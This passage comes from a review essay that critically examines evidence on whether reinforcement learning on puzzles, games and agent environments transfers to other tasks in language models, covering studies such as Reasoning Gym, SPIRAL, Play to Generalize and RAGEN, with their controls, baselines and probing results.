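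But in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. If chat works almost as well as mathematics, the improvement in code from training on mathematics can't depend much on mathematical skill. It looks more like the improvement Qwen models get from random rewards, where RL brings out an ability the model already has. This is useful to developers but gives little reason to expect improvement in subjects the model barely knows.

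### Transfer between puzzles

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, tested transfer with puzzles that a program generates, so the model can't have memorised the exact questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks in one category and tested it on another task from that category, which is the third distance. Scores rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% in algorithmic puzzles, from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic, and from 40.3% to 42.3% in cognition puzzles, such as spotting patterns.

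Accuracy on games rose from 0% to 3.3%. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that RL created an entirely new ability, but 3.3% is about five correct answers out of 150, from three runs on 50 problems.

They also tested models on categories that weren't in their training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic puzzles | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithmic puzzles | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
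| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Games | Cognition | 11.6 | 24.7 |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Games | Visual pattern puzzles (ARC) | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Some of these gains are larger than any within a category, which is surprising if the model is learning skills specific to each kind of puzzle. The two experiments use different test problems, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, large gains in algebra after two quite different kinds of training suggest a common cause, such as longer reasoning or better-formatted answers. Part of the reward was for format, and better formatting can raise scores even though the tables count only correct answers.

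Training on the collection's mathematical puzzles raised the Qwen model's score on MATH, a benchmark of ordinary mathematics problems, by 9.7 points, but a Llama model's by only 1.1. Uninformative rewards produce a similar contrast between these families, and the study has no random-reward control, so Qwen's larger gain may not be due to what the puzzles taught it.

### When a standard test set hides the problem

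Researchers usually check for memorisation by training on one part of a benchmark and testing on another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much that check can reveal. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another directly on its test set, then gave both the test. Their Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the difference as a share of the second copy's score:

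$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{train}}$ is the test accuracy of the copy trained on the training set, and $P_{\text{test}}$ is the test accuracy of the copy trained on the test questions. On HeadQA, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.2% after RL on the training set and 75.6% after RL on the test questions, a gap of 0.4 / 75.6, or about 0.5%. The gap was at most about 1% on all four benchmarks, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters.

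On the MATH benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model started at 68.8% and reached 73.6% after RL on a tenth of the training set, 74.0% after RL on all of it, and 74.0% after RL on the test questions themselves. These similar scores could mean that RL generalises almost perfectly to new problems of the same kind, but they favour another explanation, that the model learns so little from any particular problem that it hardly matters which ones it practises on.

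SFT produced much larger gaps, up to 36%. But the SFT models mostly did worse than the untrained model, even after training on the test questions, so these gaps are a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

A near-zero gap between training and test performance shows that RL hasn't overfitted to the training questions. It doesn't show whether the model would do well on different kinds of questions, because the training and test sets usually share the same subjects, rules and mix of difficulties. The researchers therefore varied each of these.

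*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that, among models trained on a single level of difficulty, practice on hard problems carried over to easy ones much better than the reverse. This difference did not show in the average scores, which were nearly the same for all five models. The paper also reports that a model can learn the intended strategy on its training task and then fall back on a more fragile one when the problems become harder and less familiar.

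The researchers also trained on 2,000 closely related problems and tested on problems that were less and less similar to them in wording and content. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so that loss amounts to two problems. But the scores fell steadily across all five groups, and the 3-billion-parameter model showed the same trend.

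Finally, they rewrote mathematics problems to include a false rule, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, and asked the model to follow it. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, often because it used the normal rule anyway. This is a harsher test than changing the value of a king, because the model saw the normal order of operations many times in pretraining. The result shows that RL did not make the model reliable under changed rules, but we can't tell whether RL helped or harmed without the model's score before RL on the same problems.

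### How far the skills carry, and in which models

These studies are good evidence that RL training carries over to new problems of a familiar kind in models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. When the rules changed, an 11-billion-parameter model did better after RL than before it, and a 7-billion-parameter model handled new card values well. But models of 3 and 7 billion parameters often failed when a new rule contradicted what they had learned in pretraining.

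The evidence for transfer to a new task of the same kind is weaker and comes mainly from small gains on held-out puzzles at 3 billion parameters. Across domains, mathematics and code scores often rise together in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, though much of the rise may come from existing ability or better formatting. Mathematics training helped with a wider range of subjects at 14 billion parameters but not at 1.5 billion. After mathematics training, models with 7 and 32 billion parameters could solve almost no zebra puzzles. None of these controlled experiments trained a model larger than 32 billion parameters.

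## Does training a language model on games make it better at anything else?

Stojanovski and colleagues' puzzle experiments don't show whether the models learned new skills or just presented their answers better. Other groups, some using stricter controls, have trained language models on games ranging from Snake to poker, then tested them on unfamiliar games, planning puzzles, online shopping and mathematics.

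### From one game to another

Atari agents trained from scratch couldn't play a new game well without more training on it. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested for the same kind of transfer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. They trained it with RL on two tasks, with 36,000 examples of each. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board. The model sees a single position, rather than playing a whole game, and names the best next move and the moves that would kill its snake. In Rotation, the model sees two pictures of an object and decides whether the second shows it turned by 90° or by 180°. A correct answer earns 1 point and correct formatting earns 0.1.

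The model became good at both tasks. In Snake, it won at least six of ten matches against each of seven opponents, including much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Xie and colleagues then had it play seven Atari games it had not been trained on.

| Atari game | Before training | After Snake and Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 670 | 1,370 |
| Alien | 450 | 540 |
| Space Invaders | 85 | 280 |
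| Seaquest | 60 | 80 |
| Frogger | 5 | 7 |
| Breakout | 9 | 0 |
| Pong | −26 | −26 |

Xie and colleagues add these scores together and report that the total nearly doubled, from 1,253 to 2,251. But a point in one game isn't worth the same as a point in another, and Ms. Pac-Man alone accounts for 700 of the 998 extra points. Counting games is more informative. The model improved in five, got worse in one and stayed the same in one. In all five games where it improved, the player steers around threats, much as in Snake. It didn't improve in Breakout or Pong, where a paddle has to meet a moving ball.

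This is transfer at the third distance, to a new task of the same kind, without practice on the new games. But the evidence is thin. Each score averages only four runs, and the only comparison is with the model before RL, so we can't tell whether RL on something other than games would have helped as much.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from well-known video games, includes a training experiment with a wider range of tests. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban with a 6 × 6 board and another on Tetris with a 4 × 4 board and pieces two squares long. The scores below include those for Blocksworld, a block-stacking planning puzzle, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

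| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8 × 8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two types of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 1D | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, 2D | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
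| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban nearly doubled the score on the easier Tetris test but barely changed the score on the harder one. Training on Tetris raised the score on the small Sokoban board by only 2 points.

The Blocksworld results are the most informative. After training on Sokoban, the model gained 15 points on the one-dimensional version and 20 on the two-dimensional version, but did not improve on the text version. A model that had become better at planning should have improved on all three. It seems more likely that practice on grids taught it to read positions laid out in space, a useful but narrower skill.

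The researchers also gave every test in the prompt format used for training, which the trained copies had practised and the original model hadn't. This may account for some of the gain on WebShop, where the original model scored only 7%. Scores on GSM8K had little room to rise. Both trained copies got worse at BIRD, by 7.5 and 5.2 points, though the researchers describe this only as a lack of transfer.

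### Playing against itself

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on complete games, with each model playing both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a betting game with three cards) and a simple trading negotiation. The winner got 1 point, the loser −1, and a draw gave both 0. The games got harder as the model improved, because its opponent improved too.

Self-play creates a difficulty for the baseline that policy-gradient methods subtract from each reward. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, and a shared baseline would credit the model for moving first. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average for each role in each game:

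$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Here $R_p$ is the result for player $p$, and $b_{G,p}$ is the average result for that role in game $G$. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without separate averages, the model soon stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell.

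The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on three new games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Pig Dice, a player decides whether to risk another roll, and in Truth and Deception, one player tries to mislead the other about which of two statements is true. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
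| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe only | 28.1 | 97.6 | 79.9 |
| Trained on all three games | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 |

The gains over the base model are very large, but the base model is a weak baseline. It won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while random play won 24.5%, and random play beat it at poker too. The base model was probably making illegal moves or giving answers in a form the game can't process, so much of the improvement is probably from learning to answer properly, which an ordinary instruction-tuned model can already do. The smaller gains over an instruction-tuned model are better evidence of transfer. Training on all three games added 6.4 points in Snake, 2.2 in Pig Dice and 8.5 in Truth and Deception.

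A contest between three models, each trained on a different game, suggests that the choice of game matters. The model trained on poker won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games against the other two. Both games reward weighing the odds, which the model may have learned from poker.

### From games to mathematics

Liu and colleagues also gave their models eight standard tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general subjects. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores.

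| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points. The other two, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the gain may come from learning to work through a question and state an answer, which instruction tuning also teaches. If games mainly taught reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would probably have gained more, because it began with the lowest average of the five and had plenty of room to improve.

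Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 34.0 to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point. Kuhn poker has three cards and contains very little mathematics, so Liu and colleagues suggest that habits of reasoning transferred instead. They had GPT-4.1 look for such habits in the model's games and mathematics solutions late in training. It found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures don't establish that the model learned case-by-case analysis from poker, since mathematics often calls for it anyway.

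The same researchers also tried training against opponents that didn't improve. Training collapsed against a player making random moves. Against two fixed language models, the trained model improved at first and then levelled off. The researchers take the collapse as evidence that their gains differ from those Shao and colleagues got with coin-toss rewards. But a model can still earn more by playing better against a random opponent, which it can't do when the rewards themselves are random. A copy trained with random rewards would have been a better control.

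Xie and colleagues ran a control close to that one. They trained a copy of their model on Snake with random moves marked as correct, then tested it on mathematics questions with images, on geometry, and on CLEVR+, which asks for arithmetic about pictures of simple three-dimensional blocks.

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | CLEVR+ | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| RL, correct labels | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
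| RL, random labels | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| RL, no reasoning hints | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| RL, text without pictures | 48.5 | 80.1 | 50.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

Training with random labels produced almost none of the gain, so learning to choose good moves in Snake mattered. This is the strongest single result in favour of transfer from games to other subjects. It also makes practice with the answer format an unlikely explanation for the gain, unless random labels kept the model from learning the format.

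The gain in mathematics is small, however, and much of it seems to depend on the prompts. During training, the Snake prompt told the model to find the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances, meaning the number of steps across plus the number up or down. Training on Snake raised the mathematics average by 1.7 points with such hints and 0.3 points without them. The Rotation prompts gave worked examples using rotation matrices and polar coordinates. These prompts are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which states that the model saw no worked solutions or equations during RL. Removing the hints had a smaller effect for Rotation, lowering the mathematics score from 49.3 to 48.9.

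Training on both games brought the mathematics average to 50.6. MM-Eureka, a version of the same model that another group trained with RL on mathematics, scored 50.1. Training on two simple games did as well as training on mathematics, although neither helped much. Xie and colleagues report that the game-trained model beat MM-Eureka by 28.7 points in geometry. But MM-Eureka scored only 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, compared with 45.6% for the model it came from, which suggests that its answers were unreadable rather than wrong. OpenVLThinker, another model trained on reasoning problems, scored within a point of the game-trained model in geometry.

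CLEVR+ shows the largest gain, but training on games has no special advantage there. Three versions of the model that other groups trained on ordinary reasoning problems scored between 79% and 84%. Even supervised fine-tuning on Snake, which badly hurt the model's performance in mathematics, raised its CLEVR+ score by almost 17 points. The base model probably had most of the necessary skill already, and many kinds of training can bring it out. A pass@k test on mathematics questions also suggests this, because the base model did better than the game-trained one when both had enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with RL on mathematics.

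Some evidence suggests that the model learned different things from different games. On one mathematics benchmark, training on Snake helped more with coordinates and algebraic expressions, while training on Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. A general improvement in answering questions wouldn't produce that pattern. But the Snake prompt describes the board in coordinates and the Rotation prompt refers to angles, so we can't tell whether the games or their instructions were responsible.

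Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which improve unusually easily even with uninformative rewards. The main exception is OctoThinker, a Llama-family model that gained 8 points from self-play. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Qwen, but the study did not train any of its models with random rewards as a control.

### A hundred games against a hundred problems

Creus Castanyer and colleagues directly compared RL on games with RL on mathematics and programming, the subjects developers normally use. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text-based games, including mazes, dungeon adventures, survival tasks and simplified arcade games. Training lasted 100 updates, with 1,024 episodes in each. They then used the same method to train one fresh copy of the model on 100 hard mathematics problems and another on 100 programming problems.

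The original model and all the trained copies were tested on the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, with three attempts per problem and up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Lead of game training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 games | 63.48 | |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.29 | 1.19 (0.38 to 2.02) |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98 | 4.51 (3.62 to 5.40) |
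| None | 56.04 | 7.44 (6.55 to 8.34) |

Training on games came first, but its lead over training on mathematics is too small to support a strong conclusion. The intervals account for chance in the choice of test problems but not in training, and the researchers trained each copy only once. Repeating either run could easily move its score by a point. The order also depends on the measure. The mathematics-trained model was ahead when answers were limited to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and there was no clear difference at 16,000. At the full length, it also solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts, 74.74% against 74.19%, though that difference could be chance.

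The set-up favoured games in one respect, because a game can generate new levels indefinitely, while the mathematics copy practised the same 100 problems. If its run also lasted 100 updates, it practised each problem about 32 times. This repetition may have limited transfer, as it did for CoinRun agents trained on few levels. A model that practised fresh mathematics problems might have beaten the game-trained one. Even so, practice on mazes and dungeons helped about as much with algebra and graph puzzles as practice on hard mathematics did.

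The 7.44-point gain over the untrained model is much larger than chance in the test would produce, and it extends beyond the games in Reasoning Gym. On the 23 types of problem that aren't games, accuracy rose from 48.52% to 58.12% with answers of up to 8,000 tokens. Accuracy improved substantially on algebra, graph problems and abstract visual puzzles, but by only a few points on geometry and cognition puzzles.

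What the model learned is less clear, because its answers also became shorter. Before training, 22.55% of its answers were cut off at the 32,768-token limit. After training on games, only 6.54% were, and the average length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. The model therefore finished about 16 more answers in every hundred. If slightly under half of those were correct, they would account for the whole gain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so finishing more answers can't by itself explain the differences between the trained copies. It could still explain much of their lead over the original model.

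This would be a real improvement, since a response without an answer is useless, but it wouldn't mean that the model reasons better. In Xie and colleagues' study, by contrast, the model's answers grew longer as it practised Snake, so the simple explanation that games teach models to think for longer doesn't fit both studies.

If the main benefit was finishing within the token limit, it should disappear on tests with higher limits. On MathArena, a collection of recent mathematics competitions, the models could use 65,500 tokens. Accuracy was 78.55% before training on games and 78.42% after. The 95% interval for the change was −2.46 to +2.19 points. That fits the explanation, although competition problems also differ more from games than Reasoning Gym's puzzles do.

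Results on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, were also inconclusive. The score fell from 9.60% to 7.20% on one version and rose from 7.99% to 8.85% on a harder one, and both changes are compatible with no effect. The researchers postponed an obvious test, trying the game-trained model on games from their collection that it hadn't practised.

### What changes inside the model

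Test scores give only indirect evidence about what a model learned from a game. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe, then examined the models' internal activity. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can work out the best moves in all of them.

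The most successful model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, raised its accuracy from 8.0% to 75.6%. The researchers had forced the untrained model to use the required answer template, so learning the template can't explain the rise. But the baseline was again very weak, as the untrained model gave a legal move only 11.7% of the time when that was all it was asked for. On unfinished boards with at least five legal moves, picking a legal move at random finds a best move 39.2% of the time, while the trained model found one 63.6% of the time. A large part of the improvement therefore came from learning to make legal moves, and the rest came from playing better.

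The model scored 77.1% on positions left out of training and 78.7% on those it had practised, so it hadn't simply memorised positions. It could also play whole games, although it had trained only on single moves. It forfeited none of its 154 games, while the untrained model forfeited 121 of 160 by giving illegal or unreadable moves.

However, its skill depended heavily on how the board was presented. Accuracy fell from 75.6% to 50.3% when the researchers drew the board in characters instead of describing it in words. The model also did not treat mirror images or rotations of a board as the same position. The researchers tested it on 359 pairs of such boards, all from groups it had never seen and each with a single best move. It chose matching moves in 62.7% of the pairs, whereas a player who used the symmetry would do so in all of them.

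Nagar and Tan trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact about the board from the model's internal activity. They scored each probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before RL, the probes could already identify perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were much worse at identifying the strategic situation, such as whether the player had to block a threat, and RL barely changed their score, which was 0.686 before training and 0.684 after. But in the middle layers of the network, RL made the stage of the game account for much more of the variation in the model's activity, and whose turn it was account for less.

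Nagar and Tan conclude that RL taught the model to rely more on cues already in the prompt rather than to form new strategic concepts. These two explanations are less distinct than they sound, because a tic-tac-toe prompt contains everything a player needs to find the best move, so any improvement in play means using the prompt better. The researchers also acknowledge that their probes would miss a strategy the model worked out while writing, because the probes read its activity at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning.

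Another of their experiments weakens the case that the internal changes explain the improvement in play. They took pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves and copied the model's activity from one board to the other. Copying at layer 25 of 28 made the model switch to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, but copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 didn't change its choice. The reorganisation in the middle layers may therefore have little to do with how the model picks a move.

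The drop on redrawn boards and the failure to use symmetry are better evidence that the model learned something narrow. A skill that weakens when the same board is written differently is unlikely to help with algebra. The uneven results on Blocksworld of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on Sokoban suggest a similar dependence on layout. But Nagar and Tan tested their models only on tic-tac-toe. The models in the transfer studies were also several times larger, and most were trained on more than one game. Applying the same probes to Liu and colleagues' models, which were trained on tic-tac-toe and did improve on other tasks, would test more directly whether strategic concepts explain the transfer.

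## Does an agent trained in one environment act better in another?

Most of the tests so far ended with a single answer, but an agent has to choose many actions in a row, and each action changes what it can do next. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same optimisation problems in two forms. In the written form, the prompt contained all the relevant information, while in the interactive form the model had to find it with tools and make decisions it couldn't undo. For example, an agent managing a warehouse never sees the table of demand, and stock it buys early takes up space it may need later. Models did well on the written problems but much worse on the interactive ones.

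Environments differ more than mathematics problems do. WebShop, a simulated online shop, accepts only searches and clicks and returns long product pages. ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, has thirteen kinds of command and returns "Nothing happens" for any invalid one. BabyAI, a grid world with short instructions such as "go to the red ball", lists the permitted actions at every step. WebShop also requires some knowledge of products, while BabyAI requires hardly any background knowledge. An agent in a new environment can therefore fail because it misreads what it sees, issues commands that don't work, or lacks the necessary knowledge.

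### From easy tasks to hard ones

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* reports experiments with these three environments and two others. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search engine, and in TextCraft it makes items from Minecraft recipes. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, based on how well the 7-billion-parameter model did before this training, and trained separate copies on the easy and hard tasks. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on the hard tasks, out of 100.

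| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks alone produced between 64% and 94% of the gain from training on the hard ones. This is strong transfer, but only at the first distance, because the commands and rules stay the same. The researchers also recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. They say this works best in most cases, but in their results it gave the highest overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

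### From one environment to the others

The researchers then trained a separate copy in each environment and tested each copy in all five. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, with each copy's score in the environment it was trained in shown in bold.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
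| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The copies gained 41.5 points on average in their own environments and 3.4 in the others. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3. Most scores in unfamiliar environments rose (15 out of 20 for the larger model), but more than half of the total gain came from BabyAI. Average scores in SearchQA and ALFWorld fell slightly. The researchers attribute this to those environments' strict rules about valid commands and to feedback that doesn't identify the agent's mistakes.

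The largest gain came from training on SearchQA, which raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, plausibly because both environments involve searching. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, which brought up irrelevant products, while the trained agent searched for the key details. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found a similar pattern in six environments based on negotiation and other social tasks. Transfer was clearest between environments with similar kinds of interaction, but training on one of the six made the model much worse at some of the others.

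The largest loss, from 28.6 to 10.3 on WebShop after training on BabyAI, is harder to explain. The researchers say the agent had come to rely on BabyAI's list of permitted actions and couldn't choose valid actions without it. But the 3-billion-parameter model had the same list during training, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

Two Stanford students tested the explanation in a course project. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on two versions of BabyAI, one with the list at every step and one with only a few fixed example commands. BabyAI scores rose from 0.273 to 0.321 with the list and to 0.323 without it. On ALFWorld, both trained models scored 0.013, the same as the untrained model.

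The students then removed the list from BabyAI at test time, and the trained models still scored 0.273 and 0.281, compared with 0.188 for the untrained model. They also added a similar list to ALFWorld, where the score stayed at 0.013. Neither result fits the idea that the trained agent depends on the list.

One of the failed games suggests another cause. The agent had to heat an apple and put it in the bin. It went to the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato instead, and got stuck repeating commands that did nothing. In BabyAI, an agent can usually succeed by going to a visible object and acting on it, whereas ALFWorld requires it to search several rooms and keep track of what it has done. The students attribute the failure to what the agent had learned to do, but the earlier study puts more emphasis on the interface.

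This is a small student project, with one full training run per version. A score of 0.013 is one win in 80 games, so it could hardly have fallen, and a small improvement might not have shown up. The training also added only about 5 points on BabyAI, compared with almost 25 in the original study. The students tested the smaller model on ALFWorld, while the original explanation was about the larger model on WebShop. Their result makes the list an unlikely general cause of poor transfer, but it doesn't explain the fall on WebShop. Explaining that would require training the larger model without the list and testing it on WebShop.

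### A model that got worse everywhere else

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got worse results with Llama-3.1-8B. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld, a text game set in a laboratory. At first the model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so before RL they fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained a separate copy with RL in each environment. Each copy gained between 20 and 61 points in its own environment, but its scores in the other three all fell. Training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0, although both games involve finding and handling objects.

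This model had already practised acting in three of the four environments before RL began, so it may have had less to gain from general experience of multi-step tasks, and more to lose. If so, some of the Qwen models' gains in unfamiliar environments came from learning the basics of acting as an agent. But this is only a guess, because the two studies also used different model families.

Training on Sokoban did less damage than training on ALFWorld, so a realistic environment isn't necessarily better for training. Liu and colleagues suggest that environments are better for training if they give the agent a lot of text to read and require long plans. Four environments are too few to establish that, so they tested the effect of more text directly by adding irrelevant details to about half of the training episodes. In ALFWorld, for example, they might add a monitor showing a shopping page.

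The details helped most when the model trained on WebShop. With them, its ALFWorld score was 25.8 instead of 17.0, and its average across the three other environments was a third higher. After training on ALFWorld or Sokoban, the average was only 6% or 7% higher. Of the nine scores in other environments, only the ALFWorld score of 25.8 was above the model's score before RL, so the technique mostly reduces the damage from narrow training.

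Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning before each action helped the model keep its skills in other environments, even when it didn't improve the score in the training environment. This partly supports Yao's view that reasoning makes RL generalise, though here reasoning only reduced the loss of skill in other environments.

### Training that collapses

*RAGEN* includes an experiment that comes close to testing Yao's view. Two copies of a half-billion-parameter model got the same RL, but only one reasoned before acting. In a betting task with one decision, the reasoning copy scored 67.6% against the other's 56.3% when the researchers reversed the usual clues about which choice was riskier. After training on Sokoban, the two copies did almost equally well on FrozenLake (19.9% with reasoning, 19.5% without). On Sokoban with unfamiliar symbols, the copy that didn't reason did better, 26.2%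 to 18.8%.

The reasoning copy had also come to reason less, from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps on Sokoban. Wang and colleagues think this happens because a model gets the same reward whether it succeeds by trial and error or by following a sound plan. A model this small may also have had little useful reasoning to begin with.

Training over many turns can also fail altogether. In several of the researchers' runs, the model improved at first and then collapsed into repeating the same phrases, which they call the "Echo Trap". Warning signs often appeared before the collapse. In one FrozenLake run, the rewards for different attempts became nearly identical around step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until about step 90.

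Their remedy is to train only on the starting positions where rewards vary most between attempts. Keeping half of the positions prevented the collapse in FrozenLake with PPO, though the method helped less with GRPO. Using more starting positions also seemed to help transfer. With the total number of attempts fixed, a model trained on Sokoban with 4 attempts per position solved 21.5% of FrozenLake puzzles, while one trained with 32 attempts on each of fewer positions solved 18.0%. But the score fell to 12.5% with one attempt per position, because there were no other attempts to compare it with.

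Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a failure that is harder to notice, in which the model's reasoning still varies but no longer depends on the situation. Let $X$ be what the model has seen and $Z$ its reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning, measured as entropy $H$, has two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

$H(Z\mid X)$, which researchers usually monitor, measures how much the reasoning varies when the model faces the same situation repeatedly. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which situation the model was in. $I(X;Z)$ can fall to zero while $H(Z\mid X)$ stays high. To detect this, the researchers use the model's own probabilities to guess which of, say, 64 situations a piece of reasoning came from. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the situation, the guess is right only about one time in 64.

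A measure of this kind correlated with final performance at +0.39, while the usual entropy measures had slightly negative correlations. A model whose reasoning doesn't depend on what happens in a familiar environment seems unlikely to act well in a new one, so such reasoning may be one cause of poor transfer.

### Several environments in sequence

An agent could also learn new environments one at a time, as long as it doesn't forget the old ones. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* reports results for all 20 ordered pairs of its five environments, using the 7-billion-parameter model. After the model trained in the second environment, its score in the first had fallen by an average of only 2 points. Carmack's Atari agents, by contrast, played little better than at random when they returned to an old game.

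Some pairs did worse. The TextCraft score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA, and the ALFWorld score fell from 92.0 to 85.6 after training on BabyAI. Skills that the model had gained only through transfer were more easily lost. Training on TextCraft had raised the WebShop score to 38.3, but further training on BabyAI lowered it to 23.0.

In 15 of the 20 pairs, the model trained in sequence ended with a lower score in the second environment than a copy trained only there, although the researchers say that training in sequence matches or exceeds training on the second environment alone. Most of the differences were small, but the score was always lower when the second environment was WebShop or SearchQA. So earlier training didn't generally raise the model's final score in the second environment. It may still have helped the model learn faster, as it did for Farebrother and colleagues'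 agents in Freeway, but final scores don't measure how fast a model learns.

The order of training affected scores in environments outside the pair. The model scored 40.6 on TextCraft after training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after training on them in the reverse order. When the researchers trained the model on all five environments, mixing them worked about as well as training on them one after another. That result is useful for developers, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because the model had practised in every environment it was tested on.

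### More environments and larger models

Later studies have used far more environments. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score on four outside tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments.

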